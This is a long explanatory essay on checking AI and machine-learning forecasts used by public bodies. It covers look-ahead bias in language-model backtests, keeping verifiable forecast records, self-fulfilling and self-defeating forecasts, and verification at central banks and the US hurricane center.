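Telling a model to ignore everything after 2018 works only if the model can sort what it knows by date. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested this on twentieth-century events that GPT-4.1 could date correctly one at a time. The model put two events in order every time, five events in 45% of trials and ten in 10%, and it never ordered a list of 20 correctly. On lists of US presidents, GPT-5 made no mistakes when it could reason at length first. Newer models may therefore understand the instruction, but they still contain the later information.

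In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a check that needs no assumption about how accurate an honest forecast would be. They gave a model the US interest rate, growth and inflation as of May 2005, told it to use nothing else from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate a year later. Then they gave it the same three numbers but said the date was February 2030. A model that follows the instruction should give the same spread of answers both times. They repeated this for 80 dates, with 100 answers for each version, and none of the three models passed.

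A failure could have other causes, such as a model treating any date in 2030 as unusual. Eliseev and Seleznev partly checked for this by comparing different future dates, and found much smaller differences. They also describe a second problem, called context bias. When a model forecasts for a past date, it may have learned from speeches, policy details and commentary that aren't in the prompt. In live use, it lacks this background for the months since its training ended, so a backtest can overstate its future accuracy even if the model never uses knowledge of the outcome.

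### Measuring the leak

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) test whether recall affects a particular set of forecasts. They give Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date and ask whether the share price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. They measure recall as the total probability the model assigns to "up" and "down". Without being shown any headlines, the model assigned 99.99% to "up" for Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan.

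They then have the model read news headlines and predict the next day's share prices, and they fit:

return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × recall + β₃ × (recall × forecast) + remainder

A positive β₃ means the forecasts work better where the model recalls the outcome, which is a sign of look-ahead bias. Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, β₃ was clearly positive. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall made the forecast's link to returns about 32% stronger. In 2024, after the model's cut-off, the effect disappeared. This is only weak confirmation, because recall was by then almost zero for every company, leaving little variation to test. The method can detect a bias but can't measure its size, and it would need far more data than 19 quarterly inflation forecasts.

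A simpler check compares a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cut-off, and treats a drop as evidence of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers emerged after the models' cut-offs, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier score. This is likely because a model's background knowledge is more current for questions about the months just after its training ended, which is a legitimate advantage.

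They also explain why partial leaks matter so much. Suppose that an honest forecast gives 40% to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. In general, if b is the honest score and w is the share of the distance moved, the unearned improvement is:

b × w × (2 − w)

When w is one half, the forecast gets 75% of the benefit of full memorisation. The formula also implies that leakage helps most on outcomes that surprised people and got heavy coverage in the training text, as the Czech inflation surge did.

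To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. When the documents for a question appeared 64 times in training, the copy that had seen outcomes scored 0.063 better. For questions with no documents in training, the two copies scored about the same.

Reviewers can estimate an adjusted score by comparing the reviewed model with a control model that had no access to the answers in either period. Suppose the reviewed model's Brier score is 0.15 before its cut-off and 0.20 after, while the control's goes from 0.18 to 0.20 on the same questions. The control's change of 0.02 reflects the questions and how recent its knowledge was. The other 0.03 of the reviewed model's change is the estimated leak, so its adjusted score is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. This works only if both models' scores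 would change by the same amount over time without leaked answers. Using GPT-3.5 as a deliberately poor control produced a larger estimated leak.

Results on recent models were mixed. GPT-5.5's score jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off, which suggests leakage. Five other models showed signs of leakage on the simple check but no significant leak after adjustment, although the test could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, argues that careful choice of model and research design can contain leakage. That seems right for researchers with hundreds of questions and a suitable control, but a central bank with one inflation outturn a quarter has too few questions and usually no such control.

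### Search tools can leak as well

Many AI forecasters search the web before they answer, and a tester can limit the search to pages from before the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues found that such limits often let later information through. Site owners update pages without changing the publication date, and a page from 2019 may carry a sidebar of this week's headlines. In one example, a search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

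Search rankings can reveal later events even when the pages are correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. The search engine ranks old pages using what its developers and users have learned since. Filtering out pages that mention later events doesn't fix the ranking.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a test includes only questions that have already been settled, the answer to "Will this country have a civil war before 2036?" must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 10% of the questions in one published data set were trivial for this reason. The Czech test avoided this problem by covering inflation in every quarter.

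### Two remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to train models only on text from before a given date. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models, with a cut-off in each year from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler copied them, which excluded later edits. To teach each model to follow instructions, they wrote training exercises using only words from that year's documents and a list of connecting words.

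Comparing these models shows how large look-ahead bias is. When a model from the previous year judged each headline, an increase of one standard deviation in its signal was associated with a next-day share return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model judged all the headlines, including those from years it had trained on, the figure rose to 0.330.

Dated models are less capable than leading models. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than leading models have, yet still took about 2,000 hours to train on a high-end chip. On a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with four options per question, they scored about 23%, no better than guessing. A Czech test with dated models would therefore show how well a small model might have forecast inflation, but would show little about o1. Annual cut-offs are also too coarse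 for a quarterly forecast, since a model whose training data stops at the end of 2018 is almost a year out of date by the last quarter of 2019.

The other remedy is to score only forecasts that someone recorded before the outcome. *ForecastBench* archives such forecasts, and Zhang and Stadie used its archive as a clean reference for GPT-5.5. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* also reports nowcasts made before the official figures came out. No training text can contain an outcome that has not happened, so this method needs no adjustment and works for models of any size.

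Testing a model on events that haven't happened yet is slow. If the Czech National Bank had asked o1 in January 2025 to forecast inflation a year ahead, it would have had one usable result in early 2026. A reviewer who can't wait can use outcomes from after the model's release, which is safer than relying on its stated cut-off. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 that gave the date of a November meeting between the US and Chinese presidents once the prompt gave its cut-off as November. The date may have been a lucky guess, but developers publish cut-offs as guidance and do not guarantee them.

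### Why a live forecast may not be repeatable

Recording forecasts in advance prevents look-ahead bias, but a reviewer still needs to find out why a forecast missed. To do that, the reviewer has to reproduce the forecast before changing anything in a counterfactual rerun, which is hard because a language model may give a different answer each time.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Answers still vary at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness. When Crane and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet identical questions at that setting, only 42% of pairs of answers matched over their first 50 characters. The model's estimates of GDP growth for the same quarter had a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, compared with 0.79 at the normal setting.

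If the answers vary independently by that much, averaging ten of them reduces the random variation to about 0.25 points but doesn't reduce an error that all ten share. A public body that asks only once may publish an outlier. If it asks ten times and publishes one answer, it can pick the number it prefers. To tell which happened, a reviewer needs a record of every answer the body received.

The model may also have changed or disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose a model that anyone can download because companies that offer access only through their own servers may update or withdraw theirs. A product name isn't enough to identify a model. Anthropic released two different models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so Crane and colleagues had to specify which one they used. Replacing a retired model with its successor makes the review less reliable, because the successor's training text may include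 the outcome. A frozen copy of the original avoids this problem because its training text stays the same.

If an AI forecaster searched the web, testing it again requires the text it received when it made the forecast, as well as a frozen copy of the model. A list of links is not enough, because by the time of the review some pages will have changed or disappeared, and new ones may report the outcome.

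The explanation that comes with a forecast is a poor substitute for any of this. In one of Eliseev and Seleznev's examples, the model Kimi-K2 had to forecast the US interest rate for May 2006 using the three statistics from 2005 and nothing else from after May 2002. It cited the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s, reasoned that the Fed would raise rates by a quarter point at each of eight meetings, and arrived at 5.0%. The Fed did that, and the rate was 5.0% on the date in question. The argument is sensible and cites only permitted evidence, but a model that had memorised the outcome could have written the same explanation.

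A reviewer with a working copy of the model can at least test the reasons it gave for its forecast. If the explanation rests on high inflation, the reviewer can lower the inflation figure in the prompt, change nothing else and see whether the forecast falls. If the forecast hardly moves over many runs, it depended mainly on something else. The Czech National Bank could not say what o1 and Grok 2 had assumed about interest rates or the exchange rate, so it could not have split their errors the way Bank of England staff split theirs.

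### What to save when the forecast is made

Most of these problems can't be fixed afterwards, but a public body can prevent many of them by saving a full record on the day of the forecast, whether or not the law requires it to keep logs.

| What to save | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with a copy of the model if the licence allows | Different models can share a name, and suppliers retire old ones |
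| The whole prompt, including standing instructions, data and conditioning assumptions | A change of wording can change the answer |
| Full text of every retrieved document, with the search terms and times | Web pages and search rankings change |
| Settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort and permitted tools | The same model performs differently under different settings |
| Every sampled answer, including those that staff discarded | The spread shows the randomness, and a full set exposes selective reporting |
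| Time stamp | It shows that the forecast came before the outturn |
| Human changes, with the number before and after and the reason | The reviewer can separate the model's error from the staff's judgement |
| Name of the official who accepted the forecast | Somebody has to explain it |

If the supplier won't provide a copy of the model or disclose its standing instructions, the record should list what is missing. The reviewer can still score the forecast, but may be unable to find out why it was wrong.

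The public body normally keeps this record itself, so outsiders need some assurance that nobody rewrote it after a forecast proved badly wrong. A cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, can provide that assurance. One common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash.

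On the day of the forecast, the body computes the hash of the complete record and publishes it somewhere it can't later edit, such as a newspaper or an independent time-stamping service. The record can stay confidential. When the actual figure is known, the body gives the record to the reviewer, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the record hasn't changed since the hash was published. Changing the forecast from 2.5% to 3.2%, for example, would produce a different hash.

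The record should include a long random string, which the body keeps secret until the review. Without it, outsiders could guess the contents of a short record. If the record contained only an inflation forecast to one decimal place, there would be 201 possibilities between −5% and 15%, and anyone could compute the hash of each and find the match.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the original record was complete or truthful. A body could also publish the hashes of ten forecasts and later reveal only the best one. To prevent this, it can announce in advance which forecasts it will make and when, publish one numbered hash for each, and agree that it will fail the review if it doesn't produce every record.

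## What if the forecast changed the outcome?

A complete record shows what a public body predicted, but not what would have happened if nobody had acted on the forecast. Officials ask for forecasts so that they can act, and their actions may change the outcome. A good forecast can look wrong because those actions prevented what it predicted, and researchers call such a forecast self-defeating. They call a forecast self-fulfilling when acting on it helps bring about the predicted outcome, which can make a poor forecast look right.

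### Warnings that look wrong afterwards

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected that Covid-19 patients would need far more critical care beds than Britain had, even with the measures then planned. The government changed its strategy on 16 March and adopted almost all of the researchers' recommendations within days. Critics later called the model too pessimistic because fewer people fell ill and died than it had projected for a country without such measures.

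Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, reply that this comparison uses the wrong projection. The researchers had described what would happen under several policies, and their report influenced which one the government chose. A truly self-defeating forecast is unconditional. If an official announces that hospitals will run out of beds in April, and people respond by staying at home so that the beds don't run out, the forecast was wrong, even if it was useful.

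Central banks face the same difficulty with interest rates. Suppose a bank forecasts inflation of 3.2% in two years if its interest rate stays at 4%. It then raises the rate to 5%, and inflation turns out to be 2.3%, which is 0.9 points below the forecast. If the bank's model implies that the rate rise lowers inflation by 0.7 points, the forecast for the policy it followed was 2.5%, and inflation was only 0.2 points below that.

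Real cases are more complicated because a central bank may also use its forecast to send a message. If the Bank of England assumes that interest rates will follow market expectations and forecasts inflation below target two or three years ahead, investors can infer that it thinks those rates are too high. Taylor says that the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sometimes had to adjust the forecast materially to send the right signal. A reviewer can't treat such a forecast as a plain prediction, since the committee set it partly for its effect on the audience.

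### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

A prominent economist who predicts a bank run may start one, as Ortmann (2025) notes in *Performative paternalism*. Lending can work the same way. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

These cases are harder to review than false alarms because nothing seems to have gone wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives the example of doctors who withdraw life support because they expect a patient to die. The patient then dies whether or not the doctors were right, so they never find out if they were wrong.

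A model can seem to improve while it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it treats only those a model predicts are likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner than before, and the model now distinguishes patients who die early from those who live longer better than it did on the old records.

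### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this problem into mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model people use. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the pattern of data that arises once people act on its forecasts. The model's performative risk is its average error on that data:

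PR(θ) = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data the first model produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, which measures each model on the data it would itself produce. Neither property guarantees good results for the people affected.

The difference is illustrated by an example from *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022). A patient has a 50% risk of illness without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. Suppose doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk, with full treatment at 60%. The actual risk is then 50% minus two thirds of the predicted risk. The Brier scores below are averages over many such patients.

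| Stated risk | Share of full treatment | Actual risk | Brier score | What is special about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 17% | 0.25 | True risk without treatment |
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 0.21 | Performatively stable |
| 36% | 60% | 26% | 0.20 | Performatively optimal |
| 60% | 100% | 10% | 0.34 | Fewest patients fall ill |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but three times as many patients fall ill under it as under full treatment. The optimal model overstates the risk by 10 points but has a slightly better Brier score, because the extra treatment makes illness rarer and so easier to predict. The fewest patients fall ill under the model with the worst score.

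None of this means forecasters should exaggerate. In the example, the doctors could see the honest figure of 50% and decide to give full treatment at that level. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that a model can count as successful if it influences an epidemic for the better. Critics whom Ortmann discusses reply that scientists who choose models for their influence impose their own values on the public, since restrictions also do harm. A reviewer can avoid much of this dispute by scoring the forecast and the decision separately.

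Retraining can make matters worse, which is a particular concern for AI systems that developers update often. Suppose the model in the example first predicts a 50% risk, and the actual risk falls to 17%. If a developer retrains it on the new records, it will predict 17%. Doctors then treat less, the risk rises to 39%, and the next version predicts 39%. The predictions approach 30% in this example because each change in the predicted risk causes a smaller change in the actual risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if small changes in the model have small enough effects on the data and some technical conditions hold, but otherwise it may never settle.

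Economists had asked much earlier whether an accurate public forecast was possible. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it generally was not, because people would react to it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can match the outcome it leads to, like the 30% in the table. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated forecasts even if people react erratically, but that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

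Van Amsterdam and colleagues reach a stricter result for a simple case in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, it has not changed anyone's outcome and was useless for the doctors' decisions. Some loss of accuracy may therefore mean that a warning system works, and withdrawing it for that reason would be a mistake.

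### Forecasting each policy separately

The simplest precaution is to state which policy a forecast assumes and to publish a second forecast for the main alternative. In 2021, modellers advising the British government made projections for each of the four steps by which England lifted its Covid restrictions. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (2022), Keeling, Dyson and colleagues compared these projections with actual hospital admissions. Admissions up to September 2021 generally fell within the projections' 95% ranges.

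Reviewers can compare only the projection for the chosen policy with what happened. In June 2021, *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* projected a large third wave if the last step in lifting restrictions went ahead on 21 June, and a much smaller one if it came a month later. The government delayed the step, so nobody could check the first projection against events. Van Basshuysen and colleagues mention a proposal to judge such models on the difference between the two projections, which is the claimed effect of the policy. That difference is the right quantity for a decision, but a reviewer still needs a separate estimate of the true effect to compare it with.

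Stating the policy also doesn't stop the forecast from influencing the public. Two people can obey the same limit on gatherings while one sees a different friend every night and the other sees only one friend all month. If a frightening projection makes people more careful than the modellers assumed, it will be too high even for the policy the government followed.

### Scoring scenarios whose assumptions came true

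*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) is one of the most thorough reviews of conditional projections. The hub asked teams of modellers to project US cases, hospital admissions and deaths three months to a year ahead. Most teams used conventional models of how a disease spreads, but the evaluation would work for AI systems too. The review covers 14 rounds of projections published between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining two values of one uncertain factor with two of another, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less infectious variant.

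Howerton and colleagues first asked whether the scenarios had covered what happened. They could check 19 of the 28 factors, and the true value lay between the two assumed values for most or all of the period in 14 of them.

They then chose which projections to score. They dropped 79 of 400 weeks because a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated had become dominant by then. On average, such variants became dominant 22 weeks into the projections. For the remaining weeks, they picked the scenario whose assumptions were closest to actual vaccination rates and to published estimates of how the variants behaved. When they could not tell from the evidence which of two scenarios was closer, they gave both equal weight. They kept 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

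The scenarios were selected by their assumptions rather than their results. This matters because a body that publishes four widely spaced projections will usually have one near the actual outcome, and could always claim success if it were free to choose among them afterwards.

For the selected weeks, the hub's combined projections beat a forecast of no change by 39% to 58%, depending on what they projected. Their 95% ranges contained the actual outcome about 79% of the time, so they were overconfident, but much less so than a typical single model, whose ranges contained it about 41% of the time. The combined projections correctly identified only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

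If the selection had worked perfectly, the most realistic scenarios should have scored best. They did in only 57% of comparisons, which suggests that some of the other projections were right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues also found no adequate data on how well restrictions worked or how far people complied, which is where the forecasts were most likely to have had an influence. They therefore treated all the scenarios for restrictions as equally realistic. They suggest a counterfactual rerun as a further check.

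Central banks that publish scenarios need to plan for this kind of scoring. In April 2026 the Bank of England replaced its central forecast with three scenarios that differed in both the path of energy prices and the strength of second-round effects. If energy prices follow one scenario and wages another, no published projection will match. Taylor later showed all nine combinations, which would give a reviewer a much better chance of finding one that matches what happened.

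### Comparing places and people

A reviewer can sometimes learn what would have happened without a response by looking at places where nobody acted on the forecast. Suppose a health department warns two similar regions to expect 1,000 hospital admissions each. One takes precautions and has 600, while the other does nothing and has 900. This suggests the forecast was about 100 too high and the precautions prevented about 300 admissions.

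But regions that ignore a warning may differ from those that heed it. For example, officials who ignored it may have known that local infections were already falling. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly argue that studying patients who received a risk score but no treatment isn't enough. They propose randomly choosing a "holdout set" of patients for whom doctors never see a score.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a score that predicts the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout set would receive normal care without the score, and researchers would use their records to update it. A serious objection is that these women would lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that without a holdout set, the score becomes less accurate for everyone. On their assumptions, the total cost of their method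 grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so the cost per patient halves when there are eight times as many patients.

Public bodies could do something similar when they introduce a new AI system, by first giving its forecasts of demand for services to a random half of local offices. A central bank cannot do this for national inflation, because there is only one economy to observe.

### When is the problem absent?

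*A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* points out that weather does not measurably respond to forecasts. A reviewer can therefore compare a hurricane's forecast path and wind speed directly with what happened. But a forecast can change the damage and the number of deaths, because people board up windows and leave the coast. If a forecast of 200 deaths leads to an evacuation, reviewing it requires the same care as reviewing an epidemic projection.

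Nowcasts of a past quarter and forecasts that nobody has seen are also safe to score directly. Other forecasts may have only a small influence on the outcome. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that this influence depends on how many people a forecast reaches, whether they accept it and how relevant it is to them. An obscure forecast of GDP growth probably has little effect, while a finance ministry's warning about a named bank could have a very large effect.

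### Does this excuse every failed forecast?

Any forecaster who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. Ortmann acknowledges that this argument could protect any bad model from the evidence, because nobody can see what would have happened without the warning.

The excuse that a forecast changed the outcome is worth considering only if the forecaster stated the expected effect in advance. Suppose a team projects 1,000 deaths without restrictions and 600 with them. The government imposes the restrictions, and 300 people die, 700 fewer than the team projected without restrictions. The team can attribute 400 of that difference to the restrictions, because it predicted that effect beforehand, but it still has to explain the other 300. The reviewer should also check the 400 against evidence from outside the model, such as comparison regions. If that evidence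 shows that the restrictions prevented only 100 deaths, the projection of 1,000 was far too high.

Such estimates are uncertain, and even official reviewers can overstate them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wrote in a summary that modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The statistics regulator questioned this wording in a letter (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives. He also said that the paper behind the figure had not made clear that it allowed for voluntary restrictions in the week before the lockdown. Readers need to know this because an order to stay at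 home has less benefit when people are already doing so.

The same test should apply to forecasts that came true. If a ministry predicts that a school will lose pupils, cuts its budget and then sees pupils leave, the ministry should have to show that they would have left without the cut. If a public body didn't state in advance how its forecast would affect the outcome and can't estimate the effect afterwards, the reviewer should record the result as unexplained and give the forecaster no credit for it.

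## What have checks of AI forecasts used by public bodies found?

Central banks, a weather agency, academics and journalists have compared AI forecasts with what happened. Some scored forecasts recorded before the outcome, and others ran a model on past dates.

### Czech GDP: one model against the economists

The Czech National Bank has run one of the better-controlled tests, comparing a machine-learning model for GDP with its own economists since 2023. Both estimate growth in the current quarter from the same data, on the same day, before official figures arrive. The economists combine all the bank's models with their own judgement. The machine-learning model is a single random forest, which combines 1,000 simple models that each use a random part of the data, and nobody adjusts its estimate. The average error was 0.21 percentage points for the economists and 0.22 for the forest, according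 to a November 2026 EconoTimes report on a speech by the bank's governor.

These were live forecasts, so the test is much stronger than the bank's backtest of language models, but it can cover only about 15 quarters. If the gap between the forest's error and the economists' typically varied by 0.15 points from quarter to quarter, the forest's true average error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 points smaller than the economists' to 0.09 points larger. Confirming a true gap of 0.01 points would take about 440 years. But the bank only needs to know whether the forest is close enough to be useful, and so far it seems to be.

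The economists' forecasts may not have been fully independent of the random forest's. If "all the bank's models" included the forest, the economists could see its forecast before making their own. The result would also be more informative if it were compared with the error of an autoregression, since almost any method does well when growth is steady. The governor says "the judge remains human" for now, but expects the forest to overtake the economists soon.

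### How a forest produces a range

The Czech bank and the European Central Bank (ECB) have each built a quantile regression forest to forecast inflation, giving a range as well as a single number. The forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts past months into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether producer prices had risen by more than 3%. The trees differ because each learns from a random sample of months and considers a random selection of indicators for each question. To make a forecast, the program runs the latest data through every tree and gives more weight to past months that often fall in the same group as the present. The forecast is the weighted spread of the inflation rates that followed those months. If months with 16% of the weight led to inflation below 1.8%, and months with another 16% led to inflation above 3.0%, the forest gives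 a 68% chance of inflation between 1.8% and 3.0%.

The forest can't predict an inflation rate higher than any in its training data, because it only reweights rates that have already occurred.

### The Czech inflation model

Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026) ran into that limit in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*. Aleš Michl, the governor of the Czech National Bank, is one of the paper's four authors. The team trained a forest of decision trees on 72 economic and financial indicators and backtested its forecasts of monthly inflation up to a year ahead. They first trained it on data from May 2002 to December 2010, then retrained it for each month until their data ended in September 2025.

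Their version's single-number forecast is a weighted average of five points in the range, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Each month the program resets the weights to those that would have worked best over a recent 12-month window, with the latest months counting most. If inflation keeps coming in above the middle of the range, the upper percentiles gain weight.

The table gives root mean square errors in percentage points of monthly inflation. The linear quantile models also produce ranges, but assume straight-line relationships.

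| Months ahead | Random walk | Autoregression | Linear quantile models | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.661 |
| 9 | 1.005 | 0.753 | 0.765 | 0.712 |
| 12 | 0.874 | 0.765 | 0.659 | 0.662 |

The random forest outperformed the best competing forecast by 5% to 8% at horizons of up to nine months, but did not outperform it at twelve months. Only the six-month difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in a Diebold-Mariano test.

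Even these modest gains may be overstated. Blaha and colleagues tried three weighting schemes, kept the one that did best in the backtest, and compared it with the rivals over the same period. They also designed the weights after a surge in inflation, partly to correct a forest's tendency to predict too little inflation when prices start to surge. They therefore knew what had happened after each forecast date when they designed the forest, although the forest itself used no later data.

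During the 2021–23 surge, annual inflation rose above the top of the forest's 90% range for forecasts made six months ahead. Yet over the whole period, the monthly forecasts passed a calibration test at every horizon. Such a test gives every month equal weight, so forecasts that fail during one episode can still pass if there are many quiet years, even if that episode is the one the bank most needed to foresee.

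Blaha and colleagues report the miss openly. They add that the ranges widened once the training data included the high-inflation months, and they argue that the model is now well prepared for another surge. They support this with an in-sample test, which tests the model on months it has already trained on, so it is weak evidence about how the model would handle a surge with a different cause.

A reviewer can find out which indicators affected a model's forecast. Blaha and colleagues do this for inflation forecasts using Shapley values, which measure how much each indicator changes the forecast, averaged over many combinations of the other indicators. They then add up the values within groups such as domestic activity or foreign prices. The results show what the forecast relied on, but not what caused inflation.

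### The ECB's risk signals

The ECB has used a forest with about 60 indicators since the end of 2022. Staff use it to help produce short-term inflation forecasts and, more distinctively, to estimate how far inflation might stray from the official projection, called the baseline. A baseline near the bottom of the forest's range, or below it, indicates that inflation will probably be higher than projected.

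Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, checked these signals for 2025. They used forecasts that staff had made on known dates for core inflation, which excludes energy and food. For example, staff ran the forest for the first quarter of 2025 on 17 October 2024 and updated it on 29 November and 28 January. In the second and fourth quarters, the forest's 68% range lay mostly or entirely above the baseline, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points above the baseline both times. In the other two quarters, the forest signalled little risk, and inflation was closer to the baseline.

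Four quarters is a very short record. If each signal had an even chance of looking right, all four would look right one time in 16. The chart also shows selected runs of the model, and outsiders first saw them together after the outcomes were known. Arce and colleagues all work at the ECB, and two of them helped develop the model. They do cite an earlier study of the model's real-time signals from late 2022 to late 2024, which lengthens the record somewhat.

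Arce and colleagues write that the forest "made a tangible difference" to how staff read conflicting data, but they don't identify a decision that it changed. Their own results show that in two quarters out of four the baseline stayed below most of the forest's range, even though the forest was already part of the bank's toolkit in 2025. A reviewer should ask the staff why. They may have had good reasons, since other models and expert judgement also fed into the projection. But a record of why they discounted the forest's forecasts would be more useful to a reviewer than another chart showing that the forest was right.

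### How the hurricane center scores everyone

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has a much longer record of checking forecasts, and its public database of forecast errors goes back to 1970. According to Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, each year staff write a detailed report on each storm, then a verification report on the accuracy and possible biases of the official forecasts and of the models forecasters had available at the time.

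Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre at a given hour, with the actual position taken from the forecasting center's analysis after the storm. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speeds. To compare models fairly, staff score them on the same storms at the same times. If a model's output arrives too late for the forecasters' deadline, staff use its previous run, adjusted to the storm's current position.

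The center also measures skill against a benchmark, a basic model that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and what past storms did:

skill = 100 × (basic model's error − forecast's error) ÷ basic model's error

If the basic model misses by 200 nautical miles and the forecast by 80, the skill is 60%. A forecast with the same error as the basic model has a skill of zero, however small that error is.

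In 2025 this system had to handle a new AI model from Google DeepMind. According to the National Weather Service, the center's staff and partners tested new AI tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions, and forecasters began using them as guidance during the season as they gained experience.

In its verification for 2025, the National Hurricane Center found that its official track forecasts were more accurate than their five-year average at every lead time and generally better than most models. DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official forecast at short range. The official intensity forecasts had larger errors than usual, particularly when storms strengthened very quickly.

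DeepMind's lead over conventional models was larger. In a preliminary comparison of 13 storms, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found an average five-day track error of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for the US government's main global model, TechSpot reported. For Hurricane Melissa, slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, show that DeepMind's model was as accurate as the official track forecast or slightly more accurate, and much more accurate than every other individual model.

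The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also ran an AI model in 2025. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article by the Miami television station Local 10, reports that the AI model predicted hurricanes' tracks better than the centre's own physics-based model but had basically no skill at predicting their intensity. Scoring the two separately was important because a forecaster who had seen only the track scores might have trusted the AI model's wind speed forecasts too.

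The official verification for 2026 will come after the season, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, has calculated track errors up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model had smaller errors than all other publicly available models and the official forecast. The official forecasters can see and use DeepMind's forecast, so this isn't quite a comparison between people and AI.

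Hurricane forecasting is the best-developed case for several reasons. The center forecasts each storm every six hours, so a ten-day storm provides about 40 rounds of forecasts, although their errors are related. The outcome is known within days. Storms don't change course because of a forecast, and everyone accepts the same measures of accuracy. The center also didn't build DeepMind's model and issues competing forecasts, so it has little reason to overstate the model's accuracy. But it isn't fully independent. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers worked closely with the center's scientists while developing the model.

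### Accurate warnings, uncertain benefit

An accurate forecast may still not help the people it concerns. Wisconsin uses a machine-learning system to predict which pupils are at risk of not finishing high school, so that schools can help them early. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues examined nearly a decade of the system's data to see whether its warnings changed what happened to the pupils. This was a practical version of a question Perdomo had earlier studied in theoretical work on performative prediction.

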